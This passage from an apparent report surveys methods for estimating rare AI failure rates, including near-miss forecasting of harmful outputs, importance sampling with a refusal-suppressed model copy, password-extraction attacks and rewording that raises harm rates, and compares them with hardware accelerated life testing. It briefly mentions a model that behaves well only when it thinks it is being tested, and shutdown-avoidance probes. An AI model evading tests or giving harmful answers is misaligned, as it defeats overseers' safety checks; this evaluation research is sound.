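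A system may handle an untested kind of request correctly. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) expresses a system's overall accuracy as the average of its accuracy on well-covered and poorly covered kinds, weighted by each group's share of use. If the support agent failed on 0.1% of requests of tested kinds and 10% of the others, its overall failure rate would be 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, and four-fifths of the failures would come from the untested 4%. The Good–Turing method can estimate the 4% but not the 10%, because the sample contains no results for untested kinds.

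The estimate is fairly dependable if cases arrive independently and the mix of kinds stays the same. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that the likely error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so collecting four times as many cases halves the error.

The definition of a "kind" matters more. A sample soon covers every kind if the kinds are very broad, but if they are so narrow that every case is unique, the estimate is 100%. Pal and colleagues studied 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting them by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The poorly covered share rose each time, and with still finer divisions, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and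 took the agreement as evidence of a general pattern. But dividing 275 admissions among many codes will leave most codes with fewer than five at any hospital. The researchers also calculated these shares from the frequencies in the sample, so kinds that never appeared were given a share of zero. The estimate is most useful when testers choose the kinds in advance, using features they have reason to think affect failures.

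### Learning from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the system came to failing. A language model usually picks each word at random from probabilities it has computed, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

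Another model graded these answers, and with so many samples, even rare grading errors can distort the results. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the comparison shows that one answer per request reveals little about small risks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures that a test was too small to contain. It measures near misses by elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to a given prompt shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the prompt. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can calculate the probability exactly in a single run by multiplying the probabilities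 the model gives to each successive piece of the sentence.

The method then converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. Higher scores mean greater risk.

| Elicitation probability p | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.60 |

Scores can be any number, so a line drawn through them can continue indefinitely without leading to a probability below 0 or above 1.

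Next, testers rank the prompts by score. Write S(ψ) for the share of all prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, roughly one prompt in 1,000 from the same source should score above the highest score, two in 1,000 above the second highest, and so on. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share follows a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the tail has this straight-line form. The researchers argued for the Gumbel family by an analogy with how language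 models improve during training, which makes it plausible but does not prove it.

The last step is to extend the line to the size of the deployment. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n. Substituting into the line gives −log n = a · Q(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper mistakenly prints log n − b instead of log n + b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later study of the same method, gives the correct version. Testers convert the forecast score Q back into a probability by computing p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

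As an invented example, suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −2 and b = −10. For n = 1,000, the formula gives Q = −1.55, or an elicitation probability of 0.9%. A tester who sampled the riskiest prompt a few times would probably see nothing wrong. For n = 10,000, the forecast is 23%, and for n = 100,000 it is 63%. So among 100,000 prompts of the same sort, the tester should expect at least one that usually works. (With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 99.98% for the original 1,000 prompts, contradicting the data used to fit it.)

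The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only ten points. If the line passed through the same score at n = 1,000 but had a slope of −3, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 63% to 36%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information and had a model write 100,000 prompts to elicit each one. They used small test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which stood in for deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both before safety training. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

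Most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny. The straight-line forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

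Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a risky system look safe. The straight-line method underestimated 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight-line method tended to overestimate the risk. The likely reason is that the usual way of assigning positions to the ten highest scores makes forecasts too high on average, which Schwarzer and Niekum proved happens even when the true tail is perfectly straight.

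Besides the highest elicitation probability, a developer may want to know how many prompts will elicit a harmful answer more than, say, half the time. For these forecasts, the straight-line method was off by a factor of about six on average and the log-normal method by a factor of several thousand. A developer may also want to know the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment will be harmful, which can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

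Most of these tests measured the chance of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale word appeared anywhere. The method gave warning in 75% of the cases where the riskiest test prompt worked less than half the time but some later prompt worked more than half the time. In a third set of experiments, which involved no attacker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a legal or medical assistant. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method, though questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how a model would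 act.

When the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability, the largest deployment was 900 times the size of the test. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer for up to 500,000 prompts, but they drew those prompts repeatedly from the same 100,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean a deployment a million times the size of the test. Nobody has checked the method over that range, because doing so would require a billion prompts.

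### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are slow to estimate by plain sampling. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed with importance sampling, in which testers make the rare event common and then correct the estimate to account for the change.

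The researchers start by making an unsafe copy of the model. The model's internal activity differs measurably between harmful and harmless requests, and suppressing that difference makes it refuse less often. They sample answers from this copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the method used to sample it. The sum of the weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

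Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 30% of the time, and each of those answers is 3,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 samples, about 150 will be harmful. Weighting each of them by 1/3,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 0.0001, or one in 10,000, for the original model. Plain sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to estimate this rate reasonably well.

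The copy must not differ too much from the original, or a few answers with very large weights will dominate the total. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' word probabilities, or have the copy start an answer and the original finish it. They then search for the settings that give the steadiest estimates. On requests for harmful help, and on innocent questions that invited flattery or made-up facts, their method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per prompt, so it could check estimates only for fairly common failures, not the rate of five in a trillion that they report for one prompt. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

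Because each estimate took little computation, the researchers could test how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from one in 5,000 to 45%. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but fresh samples confirmed the pattern. In 100 tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the riskiest rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to one exact wording, and a safety test that uses only one wording of each request can miss most of the risk.

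Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rephrased prompts to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting a real deployment, because the prompts were split at random, so most requests had rewordings in both groups, and because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier set out the more general problem. Wu and Hilton studied how often random input text would make a small model choose a particular next word, with the model's choice fixed for any given input. They selected words with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they established by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always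 produce no instances of the chosen word.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The other methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity, without finding any failing input. One of them splits the activity from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real observations into about four billion artificial ones. It gave better estimates than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but that output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

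The ranking of methods is less settled than it first appeared. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest words, and that Wu and Hilton adjusted such results using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Combining separate parts of the activity tends instead to overestimate probabilities, because the parts aren't independent.

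Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. For example, an event with a chance of one in 100 million could be eight successive steps with a chance of one in ten each. At each step, the method keeps the simulated activity closest to the failure, makes varied copies of it, and measures how many of the copies get closer still. This method was often more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method, while one with few staff to investigate false alarms might not.

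All of this work used models with at most four layers and single-word outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) develops related techniques for whole passages of text, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of children's stories rather than safety. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, for example if the system can act on real websites. Forecasting from near misses avoids that risk.

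### When test and deployment prompts differ

The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate and the straight-line forecast all assume that test cases and real cases come from the same source in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues say they studied changes in the number of prompts, not in the kind. They hope that past use will resemble future use for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and people put new models to new uses.

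Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail even when the test prompts and the prompts being forecast come from the same source. They took prompts labeled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

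This is the opposite of the caution that Jones and colleagues observed, probably because the prompts differed. Jones and colleagues produced all the prompts for each topic with one set of instructions, so the prompts were similar. Real prompts are a mixture of kinds. If one kind is rare but especially risky, a small test may contain none of it, and a line fitted to the rest will underestimate the risk. To study this problem, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and mixed ordinary attempts to extract it with a few much stronger attacks, which made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts contains no strong attack about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one about 94% of the time.

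They proposed changing the model rather than the forecast. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of prompts to forecast the risk in a large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The approach needs safeguards because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without them, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

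Forecasts get even worse when the test prompts and deployment prompts come from different sources. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training removed most of this error, but only because they could include samples of the deployment prompts. They also proved that two sources can be almost identical by standard measures of similarity and still differ by any amount in their rarest, riskiest cases, if the deployment is large enough. So a developer who finds that this month's prompts closely resemble last month's still knows little about the riskiest one in a billion.

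These methods are best suited to failures caused by volume, where the dangerous prompts resemble those in the test but are too rare to have turned up. They don't cover failures that appear only in a new environment. In Anthropic's idle-session bug, test sessions without an hour's pause could not trigger the failure. Their ten highest scores would not reflect it, so extending the line to a million or even a billion sessions would not predict it.

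Wu and Hilton were concerned about a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. They suggest designing a source of test inputs so broad that every input the model could meet in deployment has at least a small chance of appearing, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophe under that source. Unfamiliar deployment conditions would then be rare under the source rather than missing from it. But the probabilities could be far smaller than any that current methods can estimate, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident on nonsensical inputs. Someone also has to decide what the source should vary. A source that varied only the prompts, however broad, would have missed the idle-session bug, because the time between prompts triggered it.

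## How engineers speed up failure, and when the results carry over

Ordinary testing can take too long to bound a rare failure rate, a problem that makers of physical products faced long before AI developers did. The builders of a communications satellite may have only eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years, according to Escobar and Meeker's *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2006). The usual solution is an accelerated life test, in which engineers use the product more heavily than customers would, or under harsher conditions, so that it fails sooner. They then calculate how long it would have lasted in normal use.

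The calculation depends on the acceleration factor, which is the time to failure in normal use divided by the time to failure in the test. If a part lasts 100 hours in the test and would last 2,000 hours in normal use, the factor is 20. Engineers can't measure the factor directly without waiting for failures in normal use, which the test is meant to avoid. They have to get it from a model instead, so the test result is only as accurate as the model.

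### Running a product more often

The simplest method is to raise the use rate. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years in a household that does eight loads a week. If a test machine does 112 loads a week, 14 times as many, half of the bearings tested should fail within about 10 months. This assumes that a bearing's life depends only on the number of loads and not on how quickly one follows another.

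That assumption can be wrong in either direction. A toaster that never cools down between uses gets hotter than it would in a kitchen and may fail after fewer uses. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test makes them look more durable than they are. Products can also deteriorate while standing idle, and a test that runs day and night leaves no time for this. In a 2013 article on mistakes in accelerated testing, Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring the effect of idle time as one of the mistakes. The tests that missed Anthropic's idle-session bug also failed to account for idle time.

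Engineers can check the assumption by testing at two or more rates and comparing the number of uses before failure. If the numbers differ, they often replace the simple ratio with a power of it:

acceleration factor = (test rate / normal rate)ᵖ.

Engineers determine p from the data, and p = 1 is the simple case. If p were 0.8 for the washing machine, the factor would be about 8 instead of 14, and a ten-month test would represent about 7 years of use instead of 12.

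### Raising heat or voltage

A product in constant use, such as a chip in a server, can't run more often. Engineers instead increase a stress that makes it age. For heat, the standard model is the Arrhenius relation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius discovered by observation in the late 1800s. It gives the rate R of a simple chemical reaction as

R = γ · exp(−E / kT),

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), k is Boltzmann's constant and γ is a constant for the material. E is the activation energy, roughly the minimum energy the reaction needs, in electronvolts (eV). If a product fails when the reaction has gone a certain distance, doubling the rate halves the product's life. The acceleration factor is therefore the ratio of the two rates. The constant γ cancels, leaving

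acceleration factor = exp[11,605 · E · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where 11,605 is 1/k in these units.

Because E is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect on the factor. In one of Escobar and Meeker's examples, engineers planned to run a test at 120°C on a glued electrical part meant for use at 50°C. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, which puts the factor between 12.9 and 46.4. A 1,000-hour test could therefore represent anything from about 18 months to more than five years of use.

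For voltage and mechanical stress, engineers more often use the inverse power relation:

acceleration factor = (test stress / normal stress)ⁿ.

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of insulation for the bars inside electrical generators. The insulation was designed for 120 volts per millimetre, and engineers tested 75 samples at 170 to 220 volts per millimetre for 6,480 hours. They estimated the exponent n at 9, which means the insulation ages about 23 times as fast at 170 volts as at 120. All 15 samples tested at 170 volts survived, which would correspond to 17 years of normal use. If n were 7, the same result would represent only about eight and a half years, and if it were 11, about 34. Escobar and Meeker call the relation empirical, because engineers trust it for having often fitted their data and no established physics explains why it should.

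Identical products don't all fail at the same age, so engineers also fit a life distribution, a curve showing what share will have failed by each age. They often choose the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve. In the simplest models, extra stress divides every lifetime by the same factor, so the curve shifts without changing shape.

In one test of an electronic device, for example, engineers wanted to know how many units would fail within 10,000 hours and within 30,000 hours at 10°C.

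| Temperature | Devices tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 0 |
| 40°C | 100 | 10 |
| 60°C | 20 | 9 |
| 80°C | 15 | 14 |

They fitted lognormal curves to all four groups at once, using the Arrhenius relation to set how far apart the curves lay. They counted any device still working at the end as having a life longer than the test. They then used the fitted model to estimate the share of devices that would fail at 10°C, where none had failed. If a different process had governed failure at 10°C, these data would hardly have shown it.

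Engineers can sometimes estimate when a product will fail without waiting for it to fail. In a test of light-emitting diodes, they defined failure as a drop to 60% of the initial brightness. No diode got that dim during the test, but all were fading, so the engineers extended each one's trend to estimate when it would reach 60%. This resembles forecasting an AI failure from near misses. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Through Testing* (2015), written for the US Department of Defense, recommends tests like the diode one where there is a good model of the decline, but notes that some systems fail without declining first.

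Conditions also rarely stay constant in normal use. *Accelerated Life Tests* (Meeker and Escobar, 1999) includes methods for predicting life in the field when use rates and environments vary. The Arrhenius relation shows why an average can mislead. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a device that spends half its time at 35°C and half at 75°C ages about 2.2 times as fast as one kept at the average temperature of 55°C, because the hot hours add far more aging than the cool hours avoid. Engineers therefore need the operational profile as well as the acceleration factor.

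### A clean test followed by early failures

The acceleration factor applies to a failure mechanism, not to a whole product. If a product can fail in two ways with different activation energies, heat speeds one up more than the other.

Consider an invented device that engineers test at 125°C and customers will use at 55°C. It can develop a wiring fault, with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, or an insulation fault, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. The two temperatures are 398.15 and 328.15 kelvins, so

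11,605 × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) ≈ 6.22.

The acceleration factor for the wiring fault is exp(0.7 × 6.22), or about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent nearly nine years of use. For the insulation fault, it is exp(0.3 × 6.22), or about 6.5, so the same 1,000 hours represent about nine months.

Now suppose that at 55°C the median time to a wiring fault is 20 years and the median time to an insulation fault is three years. The Arrhenius relation gives the medians at other temperatures:

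| Temperature | Wiring fault | Insulation fault |
|---|---|---|
| 125°C | 94 days | 170 days |
| 85°C | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 55°C | 20 years | 3 years |

A 1,000-hour test lasts 42 days, well short of either median lifetime at 125°C. If the lifetimes are lognormal with a moderate spread (a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm), the chance that 100 devices all survive the test is about 72%. Half of the devices will fail within three years in use, and about 96% within five. But if all the devices survive the test, engineers who know only about the wiring fault will conclude that the device will last nearly nine years.

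The rule of three does not correct for a wrong acceleration factor. For this test, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.3% a year if the factor is 78, but about 4% if the factor is 6.5. Even the 4% bound assumes that old devices fail no more often than new ones. These devices wear out, and the test provides no evidence about insulation more than nine months old.

Running the test until every device fails doesn't solve the problem either. At 125°C the wiring usually fails first, and it would account for about 92% of the failures. Unless the engineers open up the failed devices, they will probably attribute the insulation failures to wiring too and predict a life of nearly 20 years. They may then improve the wiring, which would do almost nothing for customers. Engineers say that one mechanism has masked the other. Testing at a lower temperature makes the extrapolation safer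 but takes longer. A test at 85°C would expose the insulation fault, because the insulation fails first at that temperature, but half of the devices would still be working after a year.

General Electric stopped accelerated testing of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without a failure, and that result persuaded the company to sell it. More than a million were in service by 1987. The first failed after a year and a half, and virtually all of them would have failed prematurely. General Electric replaced every one it could find, at a cost of more than $450 million. Meeker (2016) includes the case in a list of reliability disasters in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*. In his summary, Meeker doesn't say whether the test failed to speed up the mechanism that caused the failures or simply ended too soon.

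### Tests that only look for weaknesses

Engineers also use a harsher test, the highly accelerated life test (HALT). They subject a prototype to increasing heat and vibration, separately and together, and to rapid temperature swings, until something breaks. They find out why it broke, strengthen the design, and often repeat the process. The test is quick and can reveal a weak solder joint while the design is still cheap to change.

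Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) can't predict how long a product will last, because no model connects its extreme conditions to normal use. For this reason, the National Research Council doesn't count it as accelerated life testing. If a circuit board breaks after 20 minutes of violent shaking at 110°C, engineers can't convert those 20 minutes into years of normal use. They also change the design in response to what they find, so the results describe a version that they won't sell. Meeker and colleagues list predicting life from HALT as a pitfall of accelerated testing.

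A failure found in HALT may not matter, so Escobar and Meeker advise engineers to find the cause of each one and judge whether it could happen in actual use. They cite a company that made a costly effort to remove a failure that only extreme stress could have produced. But engineers who dismiss a failure as unrealistic may be wrong about what customers do. To decide, they need to understand both the mechanism of the failure and the conditions of use. Stress tests on AI systems require the same judgement.

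Surviving HALT shows that a product has some margin against heat and vibration. But the test lasts only a few days, so a fault that takes three years of corrosion to develop would not appear in it.

### How extrapolation goes wrong

*Pitfalls of accelerated testing* (Meeker and Escobar, 1998) warns of many dangers in predicting a product's life under normal conditions from tests under harsher ones. One is that too much stress can cause a failure that would never occur in use. Engineers tested the insulation for a high-performance electromagnet at five levels, from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre, to predict its life at 50. At the highest level the insulation broke down in a different way, probably because heat built up. Escobar and Meeker report that a later analysis left out the results from that level.

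Including such failures usually makes the prediction too optimistic, even though they make the product look worse in testing. Suppose a part lasts 10,000 hours at normal voltage and 1,000 hours at double. It would last 100 hours at four times normal, but a new mechanism at that voltage cuts its life to 10. Engineers who test only at the two higher voltages will see life fall by a factor of 100 when the voltage doubles. If they assume the same factor applies between normal and double voltage, they will predict a life of 100,000 hours at normal voltage, ten times the true figure.

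Even without a new failure mechanism, predictions become less reliable the further they go from the data. In a test of 108 metal springs, engineers compressed the springs by 50 to 70 thousandths of an inch and stopped after five million cycles. They wanted to predict when a tenth of the springs would fail at a compression of 20 thousandths. The prediction is 900 million cycles if the logarithm of a spring's life depends on the logarithm of the compression, but 84 million if it depends on the compression itself. The data fitted the first formula better but couldn't rule out the second, so a cautious designer would have to plan for a life less than a tenth as long. Escobar and Meeker warn that engineers can usually detect only the most serious errors in a model from test data, and can rarely learn anything about errors near normal conditions.

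In the 1970s, AT&T installed hundreds of thousands of lead-acid batteries of a radically new design. An accelerated test had predicted that they would last 70 years. Meeker reports that problems began in 1978, six years after the design appeared, and that the company had to replace a large proportion of the batteries.

Ralph Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker cite, thought that acceleration factors of about 10 were reasonable and that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic." By this standard, the factor of 78 for the wiring fault is suspect, although the calculation is correct. The limit is a rule of thumb, and Escobar and Meeker work through an example with a factor of 491. A large factor can be justified if engineers know the mechanism well, but the effect of any error in the model grows with the factor. In Escobar and Meeker's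 example, a 0.1 eV error in the activation energy would change the factor by about 68%.

Using two moderate stresses instead of one extreme one can reduce the problem. If heat alone speeds up failure by a factor of 10 and voltage alone by a factor of 5, the two together should speed it up by a factor of 50, but only if the stresses don't interact, meaning that heat has the same proportional effect at every voltage. *Planning accelerated life tests with two or more experimental factors* (Escobar and Meeker, 1995) gives methods for designing tests when there is no interaction. If the stresses do interact, engineers have to measure the interaction by testing several combinations.

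Adding an interaction to the model can make its predictions worse. When analysts did this for light-emitting diodes, the model fitted the results at high heat and current better, but it predicted, absurdly, that diodes in normal use would fail sooner than diodes in the test. An interaction can also appear because of the choice of variables. If insulation responds separately to its thickness and to the voltage per millimetre, but the engineers record total voltage instead, thickness and voltage will appear to interact strongly.

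Engineers may also leave out a stress altogether. Electronic Design's *Wrong Method* says that test designers often apply only the most obvious sources of damage. The normal requirements for a military backup power supply covered only electrical power and load. The testers added vibration, temperature, salt water, dust and a drop, alone and in combination, and the unit survived.

Accelerated testing gets harder as the system being tested gets larger. At 125°C, a laptop's battery and screen would fail long before its chips aged noticeably. Each part also has its own acceleration factor, so no single factor converts the laptop's test hours into years of normal use. The National Research Council therefore recommends accelerated tests mainly for components with one dominant failure mechanism that depends on a single type of stress. But component tests cannot reveal failures caused by interactions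 between components, such as the backlog of help requests that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

AI systems pose a more basic difficulty because programs don't wear out physically. The National Research Council describes accelerated life testing as a method for hardware only. In hardware, heat speeds up corrosion that would have happened anyway. Sending a program requests ten times as fast may simply produce ten times as many ordinary trials, or it may create a queue that normal users would never meet. Converting the results to normal use is easy if the trials are ordinary, but requires a model of the queue if one forms. Engineers need to know what causes the failure to tell which case applies.

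### Conditions for a valid extrapolation

The lack of a quicker alternative doesn't make an accelerated test valid, as Evans also pointed out. Escobar and Meeker's guidelines and the mistakes described above suggest that engineers should convert test results to normal use only if they can meet these conditions:

1. The failures in the test are the same as those in use. Engineers have examined the failed units and found the same mechanism, not merely the same symptom.
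2. The stress they increased is one that causes failures in use.
3. A physical theory, or long experience with the same mechanism, supports the conversion formula all the way from test conditions to normal ones. A good fit to the test data alone is not enough.
4. Each important mechanism has its own acceleration factor. For mechanisms that the test barely speeds up, engineers have other evidence.
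5. The test covers several stress levels, and the lowest is as close to normal as time allows. More units go to the lower levels, where failures are fewer. (Meeker and colleagues list equal numbers at every level as a mistake.)
6. The test includes the other conditions of use, such as idle time, cooling and changes of temperature, or engineers have shown that these don't affect the result.
7. If two stresses increase together, engineers have tested enough combinations to know whether they interact.
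8. The decision stays the same when engineers try other plausible formulas and activation energies. If it changes, they use the more cautious figure.
9. Engineers compare the prediction with failures among customers as soon as records exist. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, developed a model that links the two kinds of data and can then predict the life of a new product, provided that customers will use it in the same environment.

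## Stress tests on AI systems

Heat and voltage don't age software, so Hong and colleagues proposed three other ways to accelerate tests of AI systems. Use-rate acceleration means running the system more. A self-driving car that covers 200 miles a day will probably fail sooner than one that covers 20 under otherwise comparable conditions. Input-data acceleration means giving the system harder inputs, such as noisy images, or identical twins for a face-recognition program. Operating-environment acceleration means running the system in conditions outside its training data. For agents, Pan and colleagues include failing tools and changed data formats among these conditions.

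Hong and colleagues called modelling the acceleration factor the key step but left it to later research. Experiments since then have measured how much worse AI systems perform under stress, and have sometimes explained why. However, they give developers little basis for calculating how often a system will fail in normal use.

### Using the system more

A developer can raise the use rate by running many separate copies of ordinary tasks at once. If users send 10,000 requests a day and the test sends a million, one day of testing covers 100 days of use. Each request is an ordinary trial, so the acceleration factor is the ratio of the two rates. But this factor applies only to failures that depend on the number of requests. A login that expires after 90 days will not expire any sooner, and if an agent's notes take a month to fill with mistakes, the test must still run for a month.

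A developer can also speed up each session by having a script reply as soon as the model finishes. A day's conversation then takes minutes, but the pauses between messages disappear, so such a test could never have triggered Anthropic's idle-session bug.

Sending more requests to the same servers tests something else, the effect of load. For delays, engineers have a conversion formula. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one server handles them in turn, taking longer over some than others. The average time a request takes is then

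1 / (c − a),

where c is the number of requests the server can handle per second and a is the number that arrive. If the server can handle 100 a second, a request takes 0.02 seconds on average when 50 arrive each second, 0.1 seconds when 90 arrive, and a full second when 99 arrive. Roughly doubling the load thus multiplies the delay by 50. Servers that process requests in batches need a more complicated model, but engineers can still measure delays at several loads and calculate them at others.

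No such formula exists for wrong answers. The rounding effect that Thinking Machines described can change an answer when the load changes, but it does not imply that doubling the load doubles the number of mistakes. To measure the effect, a tester would have to repeat identical prompts at several traffic levels with the model's deliberate randomness switched off.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports an experiment that ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers set the temperature, which controls random choice between words, to zero, so any differences between runs had to come from other sources, including server load. An agent that succeeded on a share p of its attempts at a task received a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds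 four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Average consistency was low for every model, including recent ones, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. So a developer who runs each test once can easily mistake luck for reliability. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from load, because the researchers didn't control the traffic on the servers. Some of it may also have come from random sampling, since reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, or from changes between runs to the websites browsed in the research tasks.

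### Pressing a model for several turns

A stress test can also make use longer rather than more frequent. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure, using the statistics that engineers apply to the lifetimes of parts. They took 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. Each conversation included up to eight follow-up messages meant to talk the model out of that answer, for example by appealing to an expert, claiming that most people disagreed, or being rude. The data covered 36,951 turns across nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

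Time in this study is the number of turns, and failure is the first wrong answer. A conversation that was still correct after eight turns counts as lasting longer than the test, just like a device that is still working when a life test ends. The hazard h(t) is the chance of failing at turn t for a conversation that has survived until then. The share of conversations that survive the first t turns is

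S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

A model that has a 10% chance of failing at each turn, if it hasn't failed already, will get through 43% of eight-turn conversations without a failure. If the chance is instead 2% at each of the first four turns and 18% at each of the last four, the figure is 42%. A test that reports only the final score would hardly distinguish these two models, although the second is much safer in short conversations.

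Li and colleagues compared two ways in which circumstances might affect failure. In a Cox proportional hazards model, a circumstance multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. In an accelerated failure time model, it multiplies the time to failure instead:

log T = μ + σε,

where T is the turn at which the model fails, μ depends on the circumstances, and σε is random variation. Engineers make the same assumption when they say that heat divides every device's lifetime by a constant.

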